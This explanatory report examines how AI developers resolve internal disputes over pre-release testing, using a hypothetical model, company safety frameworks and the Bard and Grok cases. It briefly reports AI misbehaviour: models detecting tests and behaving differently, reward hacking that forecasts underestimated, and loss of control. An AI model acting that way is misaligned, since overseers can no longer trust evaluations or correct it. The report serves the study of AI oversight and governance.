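# How AI organizations settle internal disputes over whether pre-release testing is enough

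## How a model is tested and approved for release

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Before the public can use a new model, company staff test its abilities, behavior and safeguards. The abilities they test for include dangerous ones, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risks, such as training it to refuse some requests, filtering what it writes, monitoring its use and limiting access to it.

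There is no agreed measure of how much pre-release testing is enough, and the people who run the tests, sell the product and lead the company sometimes disagree about it. Since 2022, news reports, former employees and the companies themselves have revealed a number of these disagreements. To show where they arise, this section follows an imaginary model, Linnet, from the end of its training to its launch, tentatively planned for eight weeks later.

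### Linnet's eight weeks

Training has no clear end point. It produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way, and engineers often keep adjusting the model after testers have received the first one. OpenAI described this for GPT-4o, a model it launched in 2024, in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting scheme for AI developers. More than 100 outside testers worked for several months on snapshots from different stages of training, with safeguards in different states of completion. OpenAI (2024) also described using weaknesses in earlier checkpoints to build new tests that would help it understand later ones. This is a sensible way to work, but it means that some of the evidence about Linnet will come from versions that nobody is going to release.

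The cheapest tests are automated. A program feeds the model a stored set of questions, and another program, often itself a language model, grades the answers. Some sets measure usefulness in mathematics or coding. Others measure how often the model gives answers that the company forbids, or how far it gets with a dangerous task. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the other checks that a ChatGPT update went through at that time. In-house experts spent hours talking with the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Models that might be frontier models, meaning those near the limit of what AI can do, got extra checks for severe harms such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Finally, after the safety checks, a small number of real users tried the update. Only some of these tests could block a launch, mostly those for harm by malicious users. OpenAI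 used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress.

Linnet then goes to the red team, which deliberately tries to make the model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Ingenuity matters more than volume in this work, because one phrasing that gets past Linnet's refusals can reveal a weakness that ten thousand routine questions might miss.

Some testing may happen outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the work the company commissions from outside evaluators, organizations other than the developer that test a model or review its tests. Some run their own experiments on early checkpoints. Others review the company's methods, which makes sense when an experiment needs more computing power than they have. Individual specialists also try the model on problems from their own fields. Evaluators sometimes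 receive a version with refusals removed, because they learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to answer questions about them. They sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay them and says payment never depends on the result.

The time evaluators get to test a model is negotiated. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper on outside testing, a short testing period fits the release deadline but leaves time only for basic methods, so evaluators have little confidence in their results. A longer period lets them build tests for the particular model and repeat them, but it may delay the launch.

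Suppose Linnet turns out to be good at hacking. The company will probably have a safety framework, which is its published rules on which risks it tests for, what results require safeguards, and who decides. The framework will set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Staff have to judge whether Linnet has reached a threshold, choose the safeguards, and test them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes separate reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, followed by a judgment about the risk that remains. A filter strict enough to stop criminals will also stop some of the security engineers who would have paid for Linnet.

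By this time Linnet may already be in use inside the company, writing code or running experiments. Internal use often begins before public release and carries its own risks, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and external use. A dispute about the launch date can therefore begin after the company has already taken on some of these risks.

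The company still has to write the system card, its public report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and decide whether to release the model. Commonly, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, executives decide, and the board of directors oversees them. The company chose the launch date earlier, before it had any test results to base it on.

### Who wants what

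The jobs of the people involved in a release decision partly predict what they will ask for. Linnet's researchers want the world to see what they built, and want to get back to building the next model. Safety staff want more time, wider tests and real power to stop a launch. Product staff have promised customers a date, watch the competition, and hear the complaints when a model refuses harmless requests. Legal staff want the company's conduct to match its published promises and the law. By 2026 the law included California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the two that OpenAI names in its Frontier Governance Framework. The chief executive has to weigh all these concerns along with those of investors, rivals and governments. The board is supposed to think furthest ahead, but it mostly sees evidence summarized by the executives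 it oversees.

A product manager may fear an embarrassing launch more than a late one, and a safety researcher may favor release, believing that real use exposes problems that no test would, so it would be a mistake to sort these people into the careful and the reckless. OpenAI calls the researcher's view "iterative deployment". David Robinson, who resigned from the company's safety team in October 2026, described it in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. Whether this approach is prudent or reckless depends a good deal on how bad the first problem could be.

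### What a clean result leaves open

Tests may not settle the argument. If testers try 300 times to get a certain kind of harmful answer from Linnet and fail every time, a later attempt could still succeed.

Say that the model's true failure rate on such attempts is *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now ask how high *p* could be before a clean run would count as a fluke, with a probability of only 5%:

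(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n* is still compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence. For Linnet's 300 trials, that is 1%. At that rate, 10 million attempts of the same kind by the public would produce about 100,000 failures.

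| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would give in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

These figures are upper bounds. The product manager can fairly point out that the true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the safety researcher is also right that nobody has shown it. In practice, typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions every day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

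A small test can reveal more if it measures how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues estimated these probabilities by putting each question to a model many times or by computing the odds of a bad answer directly. They then used the trend among the ten riskiest questions to forecast the risk for larger numbers of questions. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is statistically impressive, but an error of up to a factor of ten leaves a lot of room for disagreement about whether to launch a model.

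The rule of three is also optimistic in practice, because it holds only if the trials are independent and resemble what users will actually do. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300. A red team deliberately chooses unusual prompts, so its success rate does not estimate the rate among ordinary users. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that sampling typical prompts shows how often failures occur but seldom finds the rare, severe ones, while automated red-teaming finds those but does not show how often they occur. The paper's method works toward a rare failure in steps. It finds the worst fraction of responses, searches among similar prompts for worse ones, and multiplies the fractions together. It needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produced runaway answers.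 The researchers warn, though, that this estimate applies to their artificial mix of prompts and not to real use.

The best public check on how well a company can predict its own model's behavior comes from OpenAI staff. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies and compared the counts with the misbehavior seen after release. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the company's standard set of difficult prompts.

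It also badly underestimated a behavior that the researchers call calculator hacking, a form of "reward hacking" (earning reward in training without doing what the trainers intended). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, some 21 times higher. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for that model were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues also expected to be able to rule out only new kinds of misbehavior that would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A problem just under that rate could still turn up nearly 300 times in 10 million replies.

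Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but even many trials cannot prove that it lacks one. If Linnet fails to break into a practice network, the testers have learned only that they could not get it to do so with the tools and time they had. Someone with better software around the model, or another month, might succeed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites work by the evaluator METR on tasks that a model carries out over many steps. In that work, how testers prompted and equipped a model mattered much more than which version of the model they used. A finding of no dangerous ability therefore partly reflects the testers' methods. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently, which could make a result look better than it should.

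OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account of its update process, "Our evals won't catch everything." Other dangerous industries rely on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as a goal and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

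### What people disagree about

A week before Linnet's release, a red-teamer points out that the biology tests ran on a checkpoint from before the last round of training. This dispute is about whether the company ran the right tests on the right version. In principle it has a factual answer, which rerunning the tests would supply, but that takes time and the release date is near.

Disputes over hacking ability are different. Everyone accepts the test scores but may disagree about whether they meet the threshold. The threshold is a written description of attacks on well-protected systems, while the scores come from practice systems, so reasonable people can interpret the same evidence differently. Their interpretation can also change. OpenAI first thought that its model Astra might reach the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. After further tests, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra*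 explains, the company concluded that it did, which triggered stronger safeguards.

Finally, people may agree about the tests and the threshold but disagree about whether the remaining doubt justifies delay. Another month of testing would reduce the doubt but not remove it. Meanwhile, customers would wait, a rival might launch first, and any good Linnet would do would be delayed. Test results can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk a company may impose on other people, and for what. Some companies do decide to wait. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

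In meetings, people mix these arguments together. Someone who thinks the launch is reckless may find it easier to complain that the tests used an old checkpoint than to accuse a chief executive of recklessness. A manager may treat an objection about acceptable risk as a request for more data, supply the data, and consider the objection resolved.

### Where an objection can go

The red-teamer's easiest option is to persuade whoever makes the decision. Presumably many objections are settled this way, with a bug fixed or an extra week before release, and leave no public record. The known cases are therefore disproportionately ones where persuasion failed.

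If it fails, the next step is to escalate the objection to someone with more authority, such as a manager's manager, a review group, or the chief executive. The board can in theory overrule the executives, but only if it hears about the problem in time and believes an employee over the people it appointed.

Outside evaluators offer a second opinion, and their careers do not depend on the launch. However, they may need the company's approval to publish, and they see only what the company shows them. OpenAI has begun to loosen this limit on access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, it announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees and the resolution of disputes.

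An employee's remaining options are to resign, which leaves the company with one fewer internal critic, or to disclose the dispute to a regulator, a journalist or the public, with or without resigning. Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

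## What the companies' written rules say about who decides

The red-teamer who objects to Linnet's biology tests will probably look up the rules first. Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, and OpenAI's is unusually clear about who decides what. Under that framework, the chief executive makes the final decision on a release unless the board steps in.

### The chain at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic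 technical training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model would create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

If OpenAI had built Linnet, someone would have to decide whether the framework applied before anyone argued about results. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, major new agents (including those only staff will use), and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. It covers a small update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. In unclear cases, the decision belongs to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that reviews test results and recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. Many complaints about a model's conduct fall outside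 this process, because a model can flatter, mislead or annoy millions of people without threatening thousands of lives.

Linnet clearly qualifies, so staff run the automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how the group interprets them. The red-teamer's complaint that the biology score came from an older checkpoint belongs in the report because it strongly affects how that score should be interpreted, but whether it is included depends on who writes the report.

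The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can conclude that Linnet has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a study by an outside evaluator. The scores do not bind the group, which weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. But if the automated scores stay low, it may recommend nothing further. That is in tension with another passage of the same document, in which OpenAI treats any single round of ability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a low score then does not show that the model is below the threshold.

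If Linnet may have crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that these work, the remaining risk, and any notable gaps in the information. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable, but it counts against anyone asking for another month of testing, because such a request is inherently disruptive.

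The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, accept whatever risk remains, or decide without the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot hold up a launch by declining to finish its review.

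Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chair makes the final decision when one is needed, and so could overrule four members who wanted more testing. OpenAI describes no procedure for sending those members' objections upward. Perhaps in practice they would tell the chief executive what they thought, but the chief executive controls their places on the group.

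OpenAI's board of directors has authority over its leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety decisions, can examine how the process works, review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". OpenAI does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand, so if the directors learn of a dispute after launch, reversing the decision means withdrawing a product people already use.

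### What the red-teamer can do with these rules

OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. This helps employees who object, because it is hard to argue against a decision without knowing what the group saw.

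Any employee may also use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is applying it. OpenAI promises to track reports, investigate them appropriately, and take corrective action where it finds them justified.

How much this helps depends on the objection. The framework calls for tests that approximate what an adversary could get out of the "deployment candidate model", the version that OpenAI means to release. An employee who can show that the biology tests ran on a different model can cite that requirement. An employee who thinks two weeks of red-teaming was too little has no such rule to cite, because OpenAI never wrote down how many weeks would be enough. Someone who accepts the tests but finds the remaining risk unacceptable is disagreeing with a judgment that the framework assigns to the chief executive. The reporting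 channel suits disputes about whether OpenAI followed its procedure, but many of the harder disputes arise when everyone has followed it.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

One clause allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical ability if another developer releases a model with that kind of ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

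The reasoning behind this is sensible. If anyone can already download a model that gives detailed help with a certain cyberattack, a strict filter on Linnet would prevent few attacks, because attackers would use the other model. But it would still block security engineers who want to defend against those attacks. On this view, the risk that matters is marginal risk, which is the harm Linnet adds when the other model is already available.

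This makes OpenAI's standard depend on the other developer's safeguards, which are by hypothesis worse, so staying "more protective" may not take much. If a third company then applies the same reasoning to OpenAI, the standard can fall again, even though each company has added only a little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. OpenAI's requirement of a public acknowledgment does offer protection, because outsiders would at least know about the step, but OpenAI itself judges whether overall risk has risen.

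The Safety Advisory Group always considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds when it decides whether safeguards are adequate. This is part of its ordinary review, and the framework does not attach the special clause's conditions to this step.

Both provisions apply when a rival has released something dangerous, and neither mentions shorter testing. Linnet's testers have a more mundane worry, that product staff will want to launch before a rival releases an ordinary model, and the framework has no rule for that situation.

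### OpenAI's additions in 2026

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the new document as applying parts of that framework to particular laws.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing before release.

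The most useful addition for a dissenter is a written justification. When OpenAI accepts the risk from a model, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. Suppose the justification for Linnet, written in May, relies on a filter catching nearly all dangerous biology questions. If the filter starts missing them in July, an employee can point to that document. For models that the EU's AI Act covers, OpenAI also commits to reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined.

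The new document barely changes the chain of command. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, oversees these risks for EU purposes, but the document does not specify whether that board could stop a launch. For more detail on release decisions, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that puts the chief executive in charge. OpenAI sends material changes to the new document to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes them with reasons within 30 days.

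By August 2026 the older framework needed revision. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified suitable safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, observed that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability.

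Eleven days later OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a rewrite was under way and most of the existing text dated from 2023. The update was not ready by September 1, when OpenAI rated the Astra model Critical under the existing framework. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, and it appears not to have published a replacement for the 2025 text by early December.

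One of the interim rules OpenAI has adopted reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an immediate halt, which is somewhat stronger than what OpenAI wrote.

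Under the 30-minute rule, doubt leads to a pause, and the people closest to the problem can act without first persuading the chief executive. The published rules for releasing a model to the public contain nothing similar, and the people who want more time have to make the case for it.

### Four other companies

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions together. The officer is the employee responsible for making sure the company carries out the policy. Staff wrote up the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards, and these two decided whether it was good enough. Requiring both to agree is a modest check, but OpenAI has no equivalent.

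*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks, notes that Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an independent body that appoints members of the board, so it has some influence over the people who oversee the chief executive. In these cases it received the decision and the evidence behind it but did not vote on the release.

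Anthropic's staff could report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Because the officer might have approved the decision an employee was reporting, the policy called for a separate route to a board member for reports about the officer's own conduct. It also called for protection against retaliation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, so this account of the roles describes the 2025 arrangement.

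Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its framework requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, which is a test result that warns of a dangerous ability. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the company's examples of these bodies: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council. These bodies approve plans, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The wording doesn't specify which council will hear a given case, which an objector would want to know before the meeting.

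Meta's February 2025 framework gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI's August 2025 framework assigned named risks to particular employees but was much vaguer about who approves a release.

| Company and text | Who judges the evidence | Who decides | Who oversees the decision | Route for a staff objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
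| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board committee reviews; board can reverse | Raising Concerns Policy; summaries on request |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff reports, then the two who decide | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in high-risk cases | Anonymous report to the officer, or to a director if it concerns the officer |
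| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Company staff, then a council | One or more councils approve the response plan | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Employees responsible for each risk | Not specified | Not specified | Protection for reports to government about imminent threats |

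"Not specified" means that the safety framework contains no procedure for employees to challenge a decision made under it. Google and Meta do have general procedures for employee complaints.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides on a release, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow the process. The developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The law does not require a safety committee or an independent risk officer, or specify who must approve a release. A company could comply while leaving release decisions largely to its chief executive, provided that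 it describes the arrangement accurately.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The possibility of a fine gives the published text some force, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the text vague. If OpenAI promised three weeks of red-teaming, doing only two would be a violation, whereas a promise of "appropriate" red-teaming would be much harder to break.

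The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about governance. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and must then give its framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories agree to assign responsibility, at different levels of the organization, for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. They also agree to provide the necessary staff and money. OpenAI's written rules, for example, give the oversight role to its Irish board. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

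Neither of OpenAI's frameworks sets a minimum testing time, and neither does SB 53. Under the EU code, companies should give their evaluation teams adequate time, but OpenAI's public summary of how it complies doesn't specify a number of days. Companies are more willing to commit to a schedule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists a timetable for when and how often to run tests, for example before release and during training, as one of the features that such policies share. But a company can meet a requirement to test before release whether it spends six months on the tests or a weekend.

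A fixed minimum testing time might be far too long for a small update and too short for a model with new abilities, and a company under pressure could start to treat it as the normal amount. But a minimum would give testers something to cite when a manager wants to shorten their work. Without one, they have to persuade managers again for each model, usually after the launch date has been set.

### How the frameworks score

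Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They turned those practices into 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each. They published each score with the passages it was based on, their reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement.

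The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
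| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, has by far the largest gap. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries have already worked out how to do governance, while methods for analyzing AI risk are still being developed. That seems right, since a company can appoint a risk officer without any new research, but nobody knows how to prove that Linnet can't help make a weapon.

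Few of the 12 companies had documented having an executive dedicated to risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi, each got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven companies got zero for internal audit, which means having staff who independently check whether the company follows its own procedures. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. OpenAI is clearer about who makes the final decision.

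SaferAI's percentages involved judgment, and they measured the companies against an ideal based on a risk management framework that some of its own researchers had proposed earlier. The study assessed documents, so a company with excellent habits would score badly if its framework was short, and would score well on a good framework even if everyone ignored it. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions. Still, the findings about missing roles don't depend much on how the criteria are weighted, because an outsider can check whether a framework includes an internal auditor. Most had no provision for one, or almost none.

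### What remains a matter of judgment

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The rule depends largely on what counts as sufficient, which OpenAI does not define with a number. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

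Using outside evaluators is also largely optional. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings them in to test a model's abilities if it decides a release warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available. The Frontier Governance Framework says OpenAI "may" seek outside opinions. An employee can ask for a second opinion on Linnet, but the people whose judgment the employee is disputing decide whether to get one.

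OpenAI reports that when tests were inconclusive, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Doing so triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI presents this as an example of its practice, "out of an abundance of caution", and does not promise to do the same next time. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters in August 2026 that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek. When people inside the company disagree about the level of risk, the rules determine whose view prevails but offer little help in working out who is right.

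Suppose the Safety Advisory Group agrees with the red-teamer and recommends three more weeks of testing. The chief executive reads the recommendation but judges the remaining risk acceptable and launches Linnet on Thursday. OpenAI has still followed its written procedure, as long as the chief executive can argue that the safeguards are sufficient.

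## Objections overruled by managers: Google's Bard and xAI's Grok

In the Linnet example, the reviewers' recommendation reached the person who made the decision. In March 2023, two Google employees advised against releasing Bard, the company's first public chatbot, but their manager reportedly deleted that advice before the assessment reached senior leaders. At xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, staff reportedly warned managers about image tools that later produced millions of sexualized pictures. Press accounts of that dispute don't mention a formal risk assessment.

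### The Bard risk assessment

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release to the public, according to three people cited in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, from April 2023. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met with the executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff in a recording that the newspaper reviewed. She said Walker asked the executives, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

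Gennai led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles. The company scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that Gennai told the group at a December 2022 meeting that faster releases might require compromises. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. There was a case for accepting a lower fairness score, since no chatbot is likely to be free of bias, but Gennai suggested it three months before the group assessed Bard.

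Other employees tried Bard before its launch, and screenshots of their discussion reached Bloomberg. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that, when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash. In February an employee posted a message in an internal group, asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

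In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted their formal risk evaluation of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking its release. The same two people said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

Gennai told The Times that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She also said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had left out. Bloomberg reported that she had overruled the evaluation, and she replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

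Gennai does not deny in either statement that she removed the recommendation, and her statement to The Times gives a reason she might have done so. The accounts disagree mostly about severity. Both could be true if the revised assessment listed more risks but described them more mildly. Neither news organization quotes the assessment, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions.

If Gennai is right that the senior group made the decision, "overruled" is too strong a word for what she did. The group was working under a chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was pushing hard for a release. But the leaders could learn from a list of risks, without a recommendation, that Bard made false statements and still not know that the two people assigned to assess it thought this was reason enough to stop.

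Gennai's rule has some merit. Reviewers who specialize in harm may be badly placed to weigh it against a product's benefits, and an organization can reasonably ask them to describe the risks and leave the decision to others. But this works only if the reviewers know the rule before they write and have somewhere else to raise objections.

It is also unclear how much the missing recommendation mattered, because Google's leaders almost certainly knew that many employees disliked Bard. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21. The company said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, so the objections may have shaped the launch without stopping it. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

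The reviewers had reasons not to object more strongly. Google had forced out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in 2020 and 2021, after a dispute involving their research. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI products. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it.

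### Google's review since then

All this happened before Google DeepMind published its first safety framework, with its review councils, in 2024. In 2023, two employees told Bloomberg that Google's ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except those for Google Cloud and for sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes a broader process for governing, measuring and managing risks, which is modeled on guidance from the US standards agency NIST and includes red-teaming, safety tuning and filters.

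The framework probably would not have helped Bard's reviewers, because terrible advice about landing planes is unlikely to count as one of the severe dangers it covers. An objection like theirs would still depend on Google's ordinary product reviews.

Google's best-known testing controversy since Bard was about what it published. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a system card. Google had joined other companies in pledging to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing their models' risks. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Google might have broken this pledge, because it would not answer direct questions about whether it had given the model to US or British government evaluators.

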